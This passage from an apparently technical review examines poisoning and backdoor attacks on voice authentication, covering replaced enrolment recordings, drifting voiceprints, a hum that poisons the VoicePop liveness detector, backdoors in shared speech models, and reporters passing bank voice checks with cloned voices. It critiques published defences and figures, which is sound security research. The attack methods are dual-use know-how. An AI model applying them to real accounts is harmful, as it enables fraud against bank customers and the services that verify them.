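The backdoors described so far change a network that many customers share. An attacker can instead change the recordings behind one customer's voiceprint. Li, Baird and Lin (2022), in *Defend Data Poisoning Attacks on Voice Authentication*, studied an attacker who replaces some of a new user's enrolment recordings with the attacker's own, so that the account accepts both people.

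The attacker can then log in by speaking normally. Liveness detection would not help, because the voice comes from a person speaking at that moment.

### Two voices in one average

Suppose every recording of Anna has the embedding (1, 0) and every recording of Ben has (0, 1). The two are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is zero. If Ben replaces a share $p$ of Anna's enrolment recordings, her voiceprint becomes $(1-p,\,p)$, and the two people score

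$$\text{Anna}=\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{(1-p)^2+p^2}},\qquad \text{Ben}=\frac{p}{\sqrt{(1-p)^2+p^2}}$$

| Share replaced | Anna's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 40% | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.707 | 0.707 |

With a threshold of 0.70, Ben gets in only if he replaces half the recordings, and then both people pass very narrowly. With a threshold of 0.50, replacing 40% is enough.

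Real recordings of one person also differ, which lowers the scores. Stan found an average similarity of 0.64 between such recordings with SpeechBrain's network. At that similarity, Anna typically scores 0.78 against the average of ten genuine recordings. If Ben's voice is unrelated to hers and he replaces five of them, both score about 0.54. SpeechBrain's default threshold of 0.25 would accept both, and replacing only three recordings would be enough for Ben to pass, with a score of 0.30. A threshold of 0.60 would usually reject both, which would give Anna reason to complain about being rejected.

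A system can instead store the embeddings separately and use the best match, but it then loses the protection that averaging gives against a small change. In the simple example, one replaced recording is enough for Ben to be accepted, because he scores 1.00 against it however many of Anna's recordings are stored beside it. Anna still scores 1.00 against her own, so she notices nothing.

### Half of ten recordings

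Li and colleagues modelled their experiments on how Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri enrol users, which is to ask for a few phrases without retraining the network. Each new user supplied ten recordings, the attacker replaced five, and the system stored the average embedding.

In some tests, the attacker had also poisoned the training data earlier by putting the attacker's recordings under the names of 5% or 10% of the training speakers. The table gives the attack success rates for two networks, Deep Speaker and a design from Oxford's Visual Geometry Group (VGG):

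| Network and test data | No training poisoning | 5% of training speakers | 10% of training speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Speaker, LibriSpeech | 88.0% | 89.5% | 93.2% |
| Deep Speaker, VoxCeleb1 | 93.7% | 95.3% | – |
| VGG, LibriSpeech | 88.5% | 88.0% | 79.5% |
| VGG, VoxCeleb1 | 99.7% | 99.5% | – |

Replacing the enrolment recordings did nearly all the work. Training poisoning helped a little with Deep Speaker and did not help with VGG.

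In their survey, Kamel and colleagues report that the attack succeeds 90% of the time when 10% of the training data and 50% of the enrolment data are poisoned. These figures roughly match the results for Deep Speaker on LibriSpeech, but not those for VGG, and they leave out the 88% success rate without any poisoning of the training data. Kamel and colleagues also call the attack unrealistic because it requires access to the training pipeline, but only the optional first step requires that access.

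They also object that real systems use one to three enrolment recordings rather than ten, but the share replaced matters more than the number. Replacing one of two recordings gives an even split, which is impossible with three. In the example with perpendicular voices, replacing one of three gives Ben a score of 0.45 and Anna 0.89, and replacing two reverses the scores.

A more serious weakness of the success rates is that Li and colleagues do not report the threshold, or how often the same attackers would have got in without replacing any recordings. They describe the goal as access for both the attacker and the victim, but the rates count only the attacker's logins. If many victims could no longer get in, they would probably enrol again and remove the attacker's voice.

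### Reaching the recordings

The attacker has to intercept the recordings on their way to the service but does not need to know anything about its network. In an earlier version of the paper, Li and colleagues describe an attacker who controls the victim's home network and shows the victim a fake page asking them to register their voice again. Encryption normally prevents such interception, though a victim can be tricked into accepting a fake security certificate. An employee who could alter saved enrolment audio would not need to intercept anything.

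An attacker who can replace a victim's recordings could usually clone the victim's voice from them instead, but the clone would have to pass liveness detection at every login.

Guo and colleagues specify that MasterKey's attacker, by contrast, never touches customers' profiles. This attacker can reach many accounts at once, while each interception exposes only one.

Mohammadi and colleagues also mention an enrolment attack that uses ultrasound to plant a hidden trigger while the user is recording. The attack depends on the microphone, since many devices do not reliably pick up such high frequencies.

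### How Guardian detects a second voice

Li and colleagues' defence, Guardian, checks a new account before the service accepts it. Ben's recordings are genuine human speech, so none of them is unusual on its own. Guardian therefore examines recordings from the same account in pairs.

Guardian splits each 512-number embedding into rows of 32 and alternates the rows of the two embeddings to form a 32-by-32 square. Li and colleagues call this arrangement input augmentation. A small convolutional network, a type often used to find local patterns in images, then uses the square to estimate how likely the account is to contain recordings of two people.

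When an account holds five recordings of each of two people, only 25 of the 45 possible pairs of recordings (56%) contain both voices. Guardian therefore examines ten random pairs. It compares the ten resulting probabilities with those of known accounts and assigns the majority label among the 11 most similar accounts. Li and colleagues call this ensemble learning, although a single network makes all ten predictions.

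Training such a detector is difficult because attacked accounts are rare. If only 5% are attacked, a detector that approves every account is right 95% of the time. Li and colleagues trained four speaker networks, each with different attacked accounts, and pooled the results, a method they call bias reduction. This raised the ratio of attacked to normal accounts in Guardian's training data from 1:20 to 1:5.

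They compared Guardian with two standard classifiers and a fully connected network modelled on an earlier defence for face recognition. In these tests, 5% of accounts were attacked:

| Detector | Accuracy | Attacked accounts detected (recall) | Normal accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 54.3% | 75.4% | 46.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 52.0% | 58.3% | 48.3% |
| Fully connected network | 63.9% | 80.4% | 37.0% |
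| Guardian | 94.4% | 95.2% | 5.7% |
| Guardian without bias reduction | 96.0% | 26.6% | 0.6% |
| Guardian with single embeddings | 66.3% | 35.0% | 32.1% |
| Guardian with one prediction | 86.6% | 45.8% | 11.3% |

The version without bias reduction has the highest accuracy but misses nearly three quarters of the attacks, so accuracy is a poor guide here. When the share of attacked accounts doubled to 10%, the full Guardian still detected 91.0% of them.

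The comparison with the other detectors is not very fair because they received single embeddings, which cannot show that an account contains two people. Guardian also did badly when limited to single embeddings. A more natural baseline would measure how similar an account's recordings are to one another. With the figures used above, the average similarity between pairs would be 0.64 in a normal account and 0.28 in one split evenly between two unrelated voices.

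Li and colleagues set up such a check, with a threshold that passed 95% of normal accounts. They report that Guardian detected 27% of the attackers similar enough to get past it, but not how many attackers the check stopped. Guardian therefore catches some attacks that the simple check misses, though the check might catch most attacks on its own.

It is also unclear which attack the main results measure. Most of the figures in the table also appear in the earlier version of the paper, where Li and colleagues trained the speaker network further on the attacked accounts. The later version adds a better test, in which the speaker network was clean and the attacker had changed only the enrolment recordings. In this test, with Deep Speaker, Guardian detected 98.1% of attacked accounts and flagged 3.1% of normal ones.

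Even that false alarm rate would be a problem if attacks were rare. If 100 out of 100,000 new accounts were attacked, Guardian would detect about 98 of them and wrongly flag about 3,100 others. Li and colleagues suggest that human experts investigate each alarm, but asking the customer to enrol again over another channel would be cheaper.

Guardian did worse on noisy VoxCeleb recordings, where it detected 83.1% of attacked accounts and wrongly flagged 13.5% of normal ones. When the attacker replaced half the recordings with clones of the victim's voice, Guardian detected only 13.6% of the accounts. A separate detector for synthetic speech found 93.9% of those accounts but only 5% of the accounts that contained another person's real voice, so a service would need both detectors to catch both attacks.

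Li and colleagues did not test accounts with fewer than half the recordings replaced. If the attacker replaced one of ten recordings, only 20% of random pairs would contain both voices, which would give Guardian much less evidence of the attack. Such a small change would rarely fool a system that averages embeddings, but it could fool one that uses the best match.

### Five per cent of accounts, half of each

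Mohammadi and colleagues criticise Guardian for assuming that an attacker can manipulate up to 50% of the training data, and present their own figure of 5% as more realistic. But the 5% is the share of accounts attacked, while the 50% is the share of recordings replaced within each of those accounts. Mohammadi and colleagues also replace half the recordings in each attacked account, as Li and colleagues did in their 5% test, so both attacks replace about 2.5% of all recordings.

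Mohammadi and colleagues also introduced a second attack, adding the pitch-based trigger PBSM to all ten recordings in another 5% of accounts. Their defence first applies the frequency check described earlier. A convolutional network then labels pairs of embeddings as legitimate, attacked or triggered, and a majority vote decides the account's label. To form the pairs, the program matches the first half of an account's recordings with the second half, then shifts the second half by one place and matches them again. This replaces random pairing and uses every recording.

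The first two columns of results below concern accounts with replaced recordings, and the last concerns the trigger:

| Test data | Attacked accounts detected (recall) | Flagged accounts really attacked (precision) | Remaining attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 95% | 76% | 4.17% |
| VoxCeleb | 94% | 68% | 11.11% |
| Both combined | 93% | about 77% | 15.22% |

On LibriSpeech, the new defence had the same recall as Guardian had in its main test. It misclassified about 2% of legitimate LibriSpeech accounts, compared with 5.7% for Guardian, but the two teams used different training and test sets.

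The figures for remaining attack success are weaker evidence. Mohammadi and colleagues compare them with a 95 to 100% success rate without a defence, but that rate comes from another team's experiments on speech recognition. Their own figures appear to give the share of triggered accounts that escaped detection, not the share of logins that a poisoned system accepted. About 27 of the 534 accounts in the LibriSpeech test set and ten of the 204 in the VoxCeleb set would have contained the trigger, so the rates of 4.17% and 11.11% may each come from a single missed account.

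Mohammadi and colleagues report tests only with the PBSM trigger, which they designed the frequency check to detect. The check would probably miss GDBack, whose delays barely change pitch or high-frequency energy.

### Voiceprints that change with use

Some systems keep adding accepted recordings to a user's profile so that it reflects changes in the user's voice and surroundings. This may allow an attacker to alter the profile without being present at enrolment.

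Apple's *Personalized Hey Siri* describes such a system for waking a phone. The user enrols with five phrases, and the phone stores their embeddings separately. It accepts a new phrase if its average similarity to the stored embeddings is above a threshold, and adds the embeddings of accepted phrases to the profile until there are 40. Apple warns that if the phone accepts enough impostors early on, it may start to reject its owner, accept other people, or both.

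A small calculation shows why early mistakes matter. Suppose two recordings of the same person have a similarity of $a$, and recordings of the owner and an impostor have a similarity of $r$. If $k$ of the $m$ stored embeddings belong to the impostor, the average scores are

$$\text{impostor}=r+(a-r)\frac{k}{m},\qquad \text{owner}=a-(a-r)\frac{k}{m}$$

With $a=0.8$, $r=0.3$ and a threshold of 0.4, the impostor typically scores 0.30 against the five original phrases, so the phone usually rejects them. If two unusually good attempts get through, the impostor's typical score rises to 0.44 and most later attempts succeed. If the impostor then fills every remaining place, the owner's score falls to 0.36 and the phone rejects the owner. But if the owner has already added 33 phrases when two of the impostor's phrases are added, the impostor scores only 0.33.

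Occasional mistakes are realistic. In Apple's tests, the best version of the complete feature accepted 3.2% of impostors' attempts. Apple also keeps the audio of accepted phrases so that the phone can rebuild the profile after a network update. An impostor's accepted phrase would therefore end up in the new profile too.

Apple describes this risk but does not test a deliberate attack. The experimental evidence comes from face recognition. In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) simulated an attacker who wears a series of specially coloured glasses. Each pair makes the attacker look enough like the victim for the system to accept the image and add it to the victim's profile. The profile gradually shifts until the system accepts the attacker without glasses.

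Each victim had enrolled with ten images. An attack succeeded if the system accepted more than half of the attacker's images without glasses. The rates for one of the networks, FaceNet, were:

| Images added by the attacker | Comparison with the average | Comparison with the best match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 40% |
| 3 | 9% | 93% |
| 10 | 77% | 95% |

Suppose the system accepts any image within a distance $R$ of its reference point. If that point is the average of ten images, one added image can move it by at most $R/11$, the next by at most $R/12$, and so on. Ten additions can move it by at most $0.67R$. With best-match scoring, each added image becomes a new reference point, so a single addition can extend the accepted region by $R$.

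This attacker needs repeated access to the camera and one photograph of the victim, but no access to the enrolment or training data. The attacker in the main tests also knew the face recognition network. When the attacker had to design the glasses on a different network, the success rate fell to around 15%. The system's errors for the owner and other people hardly changed, so the owner would have little reason to enrol again. By contrast, earlier face systems that discarded old images rejected the owner more than 90% of the time after ten malicious additions.

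Lovisotto and colleagues also designed a defence based on the direction in which new images move the profile. Malicious additions keep moving it towards the attacker, while ordinary ones vary more. The defence detected over 99% of attacks by the second added image. However, ordinary changes can have a consistent direction too. The equal error rate for individual updates was about 7% for most kinds of change but up to 14% for glasses and sunglasses. A new microphone or a long period of hoarseness might cause similar false alarms in speaker recognition.

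The success rates for faces can't be assumed to hold for voices. An attacker would need speech that lies between two people's voices and would probably have to process it electronically, which liveness detection might catch. A service can also require separate proof of identity before it changes a profile. Lovisotto and colleagues give the example of Windows Hello, Microsoft's login system, which requires a PIN or password before it updates a user's stored face.

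## Poisoning the check for a live speaker: the VoicePop experiments

A speaker recognition network accepts any recording that sounds enough like the enrolled customer, including a replayed recording or a good clone. *ASVspoof 2019* (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019) reports that one kind of fake speech raised a speaker verification system's equal error rate from 2.43% to 63.02%. A rate above 50% means the fakes typically matched the voiceprints better than the customers' own recordings did. Liveness detection is meant to stop such fakes, but an attacker can poison the detector without altering the speaker network.

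### Breath against a microphone

Saying "p" or "b" close to a microphone sends a puff of air against it, which it records as a short burst of very low-frequency sound called pop noise. Loudspeakers reproduce these bursts poorly. In *Voice liveness detection algorithms based on pop noise caused by human breath*, Shiota, Villavicencio and colleagues (2015) proposed using the bursts as evidence of a live speaker. They reasoned that every fake must be played through a loudspeaker, so the detector would not need to know how the attacker had made the fake.

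The researchers recorded 17 Japanese women and played synthetic copies of their voices through a loudspeaker. The detector's equal error rate was 3.95% with a headset microphone and 4.73% with a voice recorder's microphone, but 36.06% with a camcorder microphone. The researchers note that a widely used NIST collection of telephone conversations contains no pop noise. The method therefore suits an app that records directly on a phone better than it suits a telephone call.

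VoicePop, a 2019 liveness detector for smartphones, develops this idea. It searches a recording for bursts at about 100 hertz or below, then describes them with three features: their average strength, how abruptly the sound changes between burst and background, and how much it changes over the recording. These changes are sharper in live speech than in replayed speech. A support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of examples, then labels the recording as live or replayed. VoicePop's developers reported 93.5% accuracy against replay, but *Hands-Free Authentication for Virtual Assistants with Trusted IoT Device and Machine Learning* notes that they tested it with only 18 users and four devices.

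### A hum added to fake recordings

In *SyntheticPop*, Jamdar and Belman (2025) rebuilt VoicePop, whose code and data were not public, and trained it on part of the ASVspoof 2019 collection. The training set has 2,580 genuine recordings and 22,800 spoofed (fake) ones, and the evaluation set has 7,355 genuine and 63,882 spoofed.

The SyntheticPop attack adds a steady low hum to 20% of the training recordings labelled as spoofs. VoicePop wrongly detects the hum as a long series of pops. A control experiment flipped 20% of the labels and left the audio unchanged. The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of 69% under normal conditions, 37% after label flipping and 14% after SyntheticPop, with an attack success rate of over 95%.

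All these figures come from the same evaluation set, as one can check by combining the error rates with the numbers of recordings. The training sets differ, however. The 69% comes from a detector trained on all 25,380 recordings, while both attacks used a smaller set of 2,580 genuine recordings and 2,580 spoofs. A clean detector trained on that smaller set reached only 37.52%. In the table below, the last column is the average of the shares of genuine recordings and spoofs that the detector classified correctly, and the last two rows show detectors that ignore the recording altogether:

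| Detector | Genuine accepted | Spoofs accepted | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, full training set | 74.46% | 31.31% | 69.29% | 71.6% |
| Clean, smaller set | 20.86% | 60.56% | 37.52% | 30.2% |
| Labels flipped, smaller set | 21.32% | 60.96% | 37.21% | 30.2% |
| SyntheticPop, smaller set | 100% | 95.88% | 14.01% | 52.1% |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 10.3% | 50% |
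| Rejects everything | 0% | 0% | 89.7% | 50% |

About 32 points of the 55-point fall from 69% to 14% therefore come from the smaller training set, and 23.5 come from the poisoning. Jamdar and Belman use the smaller set as the baseline in their detailed comparison, but the abstract does not mention it.

The success rate of over 95% also overstates the attack's effect, because the clean detector already accepted 60.56% of the spoofs. Label flipping raised this by only 0.4 percentage points, and SyntheticPop raised it by 35.3. The attacker altered only training data, so the rate was measured on ordinary spoofs without a hum. The attack therefore weakens the detector against everyone's fakes rather than creating a backdoor, and an operator could notice this by testing the detector on a few known fakes.

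It is unclear how much the hum contributed, because the two papers by Jamdar and Belman describe the labels differently. *SyntheticPop* describes altering recordings labelled as spoofs but does not mention changing their labels. Their later paper says the attack also relabelled these recordings as genuine. If so, comparing the attack with label flipping isolates the effect of the hum, which raised the acceptance of spoofs from 60.96% to 95.88%.

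If the labels stayed the same, the detector may instead have learned that a hum indicates a fake, and so accepted nearly everything without one. That would explain why it accepted every genuine recording and most of the spoofs. This explanation is almost the opposite of Jamdar and Belman's, which is that the hum taught the detector to confuse fake pops with real ones.

### What an accuracy of 14% means

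Spoofs make up almost nine tenths of the evaluation set. If $g$ is the share of genuine recordings that a detector accepts and $r$ is the share of spoofs that it rejects, its accuracy is

$$\frac{7355\,g+63882\,r}{71237}\approx0.103\,g+0.897\,r$$

Accuracy on this set therefore mainly measures how many spoofs the detector rejects. A detector that accepts everything would score 10.3%, so 14% means the poisoned detector accepted nearly everything. On a set with equal numbers of genuine recordings and spoofs, the poisoned detector would score 52%. The imbalance also makes the clean detector's 69% look better than it is, since a detector that rejected every recording would score 89.7%.

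Wang and colleagues designed the collection for a different measure, which combines the detector's errors with those of a speaker verification system. An equal error rate would also have helped, because Jamdar and Belman used different thresholds for their detectors: 0.61 with the full training set, 0.50 with the smaller one and 0.48 after label flipping.

The clean detector trained on the smaller set accepted spoofs almost three times as often as genuine speech, so reversing every decision would have raised its accuracy from 37.5% to 62.5%. Jamdar and Belman suggest that it had too little training data, but that should leave a detector close to guessing, and this one was wrong more often than right.

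New kinds of fakes could mislead a detector in this way. The training spoofs came from six speech synthesis and voice conversion programs, and 11 of the 13 programs used for the evaluation set were new. Yet the full training set contained fakes from the same six programs and produced no such reversal. Swapping the two labels somewhere in the software would also produce this pattern, and the published results do not establish the cause. If the same mistake affected the poisoned detector, that detector actually rejected nearly everyone, which would inconvenience customers but not help a fraudster.

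They do make the control hard to interpret. Jamdar and Belman conclude that VoicePop is resilient to label flipping, but an attack is unlikely to do much more damage to a detector that already gets most decisions wrong. To test this properly, they would have needed to flip labels in the full training set.

### Bursts where speech would produce them

A hum throughout a recording is easy to hear and to see in a plot of the sound. Jamdar and Belman (2026), in *Pop Goes the Verifier*, tried to make the poisoned recordings less conspicuous. They transcribed genuine recordings and used FastSpeech 2, a text-to-speech program, to generate speech from the transcripts. They modified the program to add short, low bursts of varying strength and length at consonants such as "p" and "b", and added faint noise over the result.

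They again poisoned 20% of the data and used the smaller training set. A further control used speech from the same program without the bursts. The last column below gives a score for similarity to human speech, based on statistical patterns in the sound. Real human recordings scored 0.741, and higher is more human:

| Training data | Genuine accepted | Spoofs accepted | Accuracy | Similarity to human speech |
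|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20.86% | 60.56% | 37.52% | – |
| SyntheticPop | 100% | 95.88% | 14.01% | 0.588 |
| Synthetic speech with bursts | 89.53% | 81.70% | 25.66% | 0.528 |
| Synthetic speech without bursts | 91.91% | 84.29% | 23.61% | 0.565 |

Jamdar and Belman describe the new attack as less damaging but better concealed than the earlier one. It let through 81.70% of spoofs instead of 95.88%, but the poisoned recordings have no continuous hum.

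In the control, poisoning with synthetic speech that lacked the bursts let through slightly more spoofs, so the damage came from the synthetic speech, not the bursts. Yet label flipping, which also presents fake speech as genuine, had almost no effect. The flipped recordings came from six programs and many voices, while the FastSpeech 2 recordings all came from one program and varied little in pitch and timing. As with wrong speaker labels, many similar errors may do more harm than the same number of varied ones.

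The evidence for concealment is also mixed. Jamdar and Belman judged it from plots of the sound and had no listeners compare the recordings. In one of their plots, the bursts stand out beside the same words without them. The similarity score was lowest for the supposedly stealthier recordings, and SyntheticPop's hum scored higher than either kind of FastSpeech 2 speech. A defender who measured these statistics would find the new recordings easier to distinguish from human speech.

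The voice could also reveal the poisoned recordings. Jamdar and Belman used a version of FastSpeech 2 trained on recordings of a single woman, so hundreds of poisoned recordings probably share one voice. A speaker recognition network could group them together, unless the attacker used a program with more voices.

### A fifth of a small training set

Both papers give the poisoning rate as 20%, but of different things. In its abstract, *SyntheticPop* gives it as 20% of the training data, but in its description of the experiment, as 20% of the samples labelled as spoofs. In the smaller training set, these are 1,032 and 516 recordings respectively. Either is a large share compared with the speaker backdoors described earlier, some of which needed less than 1% of the training data. The 516 recordings would make up only 2% of the full training set, on which neither attack was tested.

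Jamdar and Belman acknowledge that 20% may be more than a real attacker could alter, and say they kept it to allow a fair comparison with their first attack. They did not test smaller shares or check whether the differences between attacks were statistically significant.

They also assume an attacker who knows exactly how VoicePop works and how the operator trains it. The attacker may not need to know this much. Their control without bursts used no knowledge of pop noise and did just as much damage, so an attacker who knew only that the operator was collecting genuine speech might achieve a similar result. They could have tested this directly by trying the poisoned data on another detector, but they did not.

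### The wrong kind of fake

VoicePop was built to detect replay, but the experiments probably included no replayed speech. Jamdar and Belman list replay attacks among the contents of their dataset, but the numbers of recordings exactly match what Wang and colleagues call the logical access part of the collection, which contains only synthetic and converted speech. These fakes never passed through a loudspeaker, a room or a microphone, so they lack the changes that VoicePop looks for.

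The genuine recordings may also contain few pops. They come from a studio speech collection designed for voice cloning, and Shiota and colleagues say that speakers recording for synthesis normally use a filter that blocks their breath. A fairer test could use the corpus from *POCO* (Akimoto, Liew and colleagues, 2020), which pairs live speech containing pop noise with recordings without it. Jamdar and Belman recommend further tests on a single type of attack.

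The rebuilt VoicePop detector makes far more errors than current ones. *Spooftral* (Weizman, Ben-Shimol and Lapidot, 2026) reports an equal error rate of 0.41% on the same evaluation set for a large audio-language model further trained to detect spoofs. At that rate, the model would wrongly reject about 30 genuine recordings and accept about 260 spoofs. The best clean version of the rebuilt VoicePop wrongly rejected about 1,880 genuine recordings and accepted about 20,000 spoofs.

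### Modern detectors and their training data

A detector with a low error rate on clean data may still be vulnerable to poisoning. Published experiments on poisoning current neural detectors of fake speech seem to be very rare, if any exist. Kamel and colleagues, whose survey covers research up to March 2026, call data poisoning underexplored in audio and note the lack of standard benchmarks.

The closest parallel is an attack on face liveness detectors. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) describes a backdoor that makes a detector classify a particular fake as live when it contains a hidden pattern. This would be harder to notice than the damage to VoicePop, because the detector would still reject ordinary fakes in a test. The paper also reports that little research exists on such attacks, even for faces.

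An attacker could also tamper with the shared speech models on which detectors are built. Weizman and colleagues say that detectors built on models such as HuBERT and WavLM now dominate the field, and Yun and colleagues planted a backdoor in both of those models. The trigger, such as a siren, hides the differences between recordings. A spoof detector built on the altered model might therefore give the same answer to everyone who played the trigger, but the attacker would not have chosen whether that answer was "genuine" or "fake". Getting fakes accepted reliably would probably require a different backdoor.

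These detectors also need a steady supply of new training data, which exposes them to the same risk of poisoning as speaker networks. *Spooftral*'s error rate rose from 0.41% to 6.46% on a collection with telephone compression. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) reports that background noise raised another detector's error rate from 0.83% to 16.24%, and that training with added noise lowered it to 2.55%. Replay, the problem VoicePop was meant to solve, also still matters. In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025), Müller, Kawa and colleagues played fake speech through loudspeakers and recorded it again, which raised the error rate of the best of six detectors from 4.7% to 18.2%.

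### A sound speaker network behind a broken check

If the liveness detector fails, a stranger speaking normally still scores just as low against the voiceprint, but a fraudster with a good voice clone no longer faces the main obstacle.

Suppose the speaker network accepts 60% of cloned customer voices and a working liveness detector accepts 1%. If the two decisions are independent, 0.6% of clones pass both checks. If poisoning raises the detector's acceptance rate to 82%, about 49% pass, even though the speaker network, the voiceprints and the threshold are unchanged. The network's equal error rate would not reveal the problem, because researchers normally measure it with recordings of real people.

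A broken liveness check would also make earlier attacks such as MasterKey and GDBack more practical, because both rely on played audio.

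## Voice checks at banks in the age of voice cloning

Data poisoning is one of several risks to banks that verify customers by voice. It is probably not the most pressing, because a fraudster with a good clone of a customer's voice can attack a bank without poisoning any data.

Banks use voice checks mainly on the telephone, where a few spoken words replace a PIN or security questions. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* also lists account sign-in and enrolling new customers among the uses of voice and video biometrics. Kamel and colleagues name JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and TD Bank as users in the United States. Bank of Ireland invested €34 million in 2024, and its voice identification now handles about 11,000 calls a day.

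If such a system wrongly rejected 3% of callers, 330 people a day would have to prove their identity another way. Services then usually fall back on a PIN, security questions or an employee, according to Kamel and colleagues. A fraudster can reach the same fallback by failing the voice check on purpose, so a voice check cannot make an account safer than its fallback.

Outsiders know little about how well banks' voice checks work. Kamel and colleagues say banks rarely publish internal audits, and much of their own account of deployment relies on press reports and market research.

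In October 2026, Italian banks told the business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore how they guard against access with cloned voices (*Voice cloning e banche*, 2026). A month earlier, the Italian press had revealed a fraud of about €95 million at a private bank, in which a cloned voice played an important part.

### A lawyer's voice at Fideuram

In February 2026, the chairman of Fideuram, Intesa Sanpaolo's private banking arm, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram sembra uscita da un film* (2026), which follows an account in Corriere della Sera, describes the steps. The message asked for urgent transfers for an international deal and hinted at technical problems that kept Intesa from acting directly. Then a caller claimed to be the managing partner of a law firm. The chairman knew this lawyer personally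 and thought he recognised the voice, which the fraudsters had cloned. Emails that seemed to come from the law firm supplied the account details, and the chairman asked the finance director to make the transfers.

The money went mainly to China and Hong Kong. According to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), citing two people familiar with the matter, roughly €53 million has been recovered and some €36 million is still missing. These figures leave about €6 million of the €95 million unexplained. Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment.

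The cloned voice deceived a person, and neither news report mentions an automated voice check. Such a check on the chairman would not have helped, because the fraudsters persuaded the real chairman to give the order rather than impersonating him or logging in to an account. He would have passed any test of his identity. Calling the lawyer or the chief executive back on a known number would have been a better safeguard. The bank limited its loss by noticing irregularities in the transfers and quickly alerting other banks. One of them, in China, returned €40 million immediately.

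il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026) reports two more frauds against Italian banks, of €24 million and €2 million.

In many well-known cases of voice fraud, a cloned voice deceives a person. Kamel and colleagues cite three cases as evidence that weaknesses in voice authentication now lead to large-scale fraud, but they do not mention an automated voice check in any of them. In 2019, a cloned chief executive's voice persuaded a British energy executive to transfer €220,000. In 2020, criminals used a synthetic voice and false emails to take about $35 million from a bank in the United Arab Emirates. In 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup transferred $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of several executives. These cases show that clones can convince people, but not that they can pass speaker verification.

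### Reporters who cloned their own voices

The clearest public evidence about automated checks comes from journalists who attacked their own accounts. In February 2023, the Vice reporter Joseph Cox used a cloned voice to get into his Lloyds Bank account. TechFinitive's *Journalist Breaks Bank Security With AI Voice* says Cox gave about five minutes of recorded speech to ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company. The bank's system rejected the first few attempts. Cox then had the program read a longer text, which made the rhythm more natural, and the new recording passed. Lloyds said it knew of no such fraud against its customers.

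Two months later, Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal got past her bank's voice check with a clone of her voice, according to the OECD's *AI Deepfake Clone Successfully Bypasses Bank Security and Deceives Family* (2023). The BBC's *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks* describes a BBC reporter doing the same at Santander and Halifax. The test was part of the broadcaster's Scam Safe Week in late 2024, according to tech360.tv's *Cloned Voices Successfully Beat Bank Security Checks* (2024). At Santander, the clone spoke the fixed phrase the bank asked for, "my voice is my password".

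The Santander system had also recognised the reporter's registered phone number before it asked for the phrase, so a stranger would have had to call from that number or spoof it. That is an obstacle, though not a large one for a skilled fraudster, since Il Post describes false caller identities as a normal part of this kind of crime.

These tests show that clones could pass at four banks, but they do not give a success rate. Each reporter could supply as much clean speech as the program needed, and a reporter whose clone failed would have had less reason to publish. The number of attempts also matters, as it did with the 20 tones. A clone with a one in five chance of passing each time would have a 67% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. Cox also improved the recording between attempts, which a fraudster could do as well. The tests are two to three years old, so cloning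 programs and the banks' defences may have changed since.

A bank needs to know how many current voice clones pass its own system, both with and without the spoofing detector. Laboratory results do not establish this either. The sharp rise in error rates on synthetic speech reported with ASVspoof 2019 was measured with older synthesis programs and a different speaker network.

It can measure this with clones of employees who agree to take part. If none of $n$ independent attempts succeeds, the bank can be 95% confident that the true pass rate $q$ is below about $3/n$, because

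$$(1-q)^n\le 0.05\quad\text{when}\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}\approx\frac{3}{q}$$

To show that fewer than 1% of clones pass, a bank would need about 300 attempts with no successes, spread over many voices and several cloning programs. Repeating the test after each update would also help reveal damage to the detector. If the pass rate rises with the detector on but not with it off, the speaker network is probably not the cause.

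### NIST's ban and two withdrawn services

The strongest official position against voice checks comes from the United States. The current version of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (July 2025) states that "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used", with no exception for systems with liveness detection. The guidelines cover people who use government information systems over networks, so they do not bind private banks, though banks may treat them as a benchmark.

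According to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*, the guidelines were still current in mid-2026, when the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, published criteria for them.

NIST allows even face and fingerprint recognition only together with a physical authenticator, such as a phone or security key that holds a secret. The service must offer an alternative without biometrics. The limit of one false match in 10,000 applies to every demographic group, and the service should reject fewer than 5% of genuine attempts. NIST also recommends that fewer than 7% of attempts with fake or replayed samples succeed.

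Voice checks might have trouble meeting the accuracy requirements even without cloning. In the deliberately hard test described near the beginning, a network rejected 27.9% of genuine trials when set to allow one false acceptance in 10,000 impostor trials. That figure would be lower with ordinary impostors and a better network, but higher over a telephone line and with years between calls.

Two large technology companies have also withdrawn from the market. Microsoft stopped taking new registrations for its speaker recognition service, according to its *Limited Access to Speaker Recognition*. It then announced in *What is speaker recognition?* that it would retire the service on 30 September 2025. The notice gives no reason.

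Amazon launched Voice ID for call centres in 2021. AWS, its cloud computing company, announced in a newsletter that new sign-ups would end on 20 May 2025 and support a year later. AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer* confirms the date support ends. To detect spoofing, the service gave each caller a separate score from 0 to 100 for the likelihood of a fake voice, as AWS's *VoiceSpoofingRisk* explains.

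The evidence does not show that cloning defeated these products. AWS says only that it decided to end support after "careful consideration". Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* (2025) reports that Amazon pointed customers to another seller of voice biometrics, which would be odd if it considered the technology useless. A consultant quoted in the article blames a lack of investment and expertise at Amazon.

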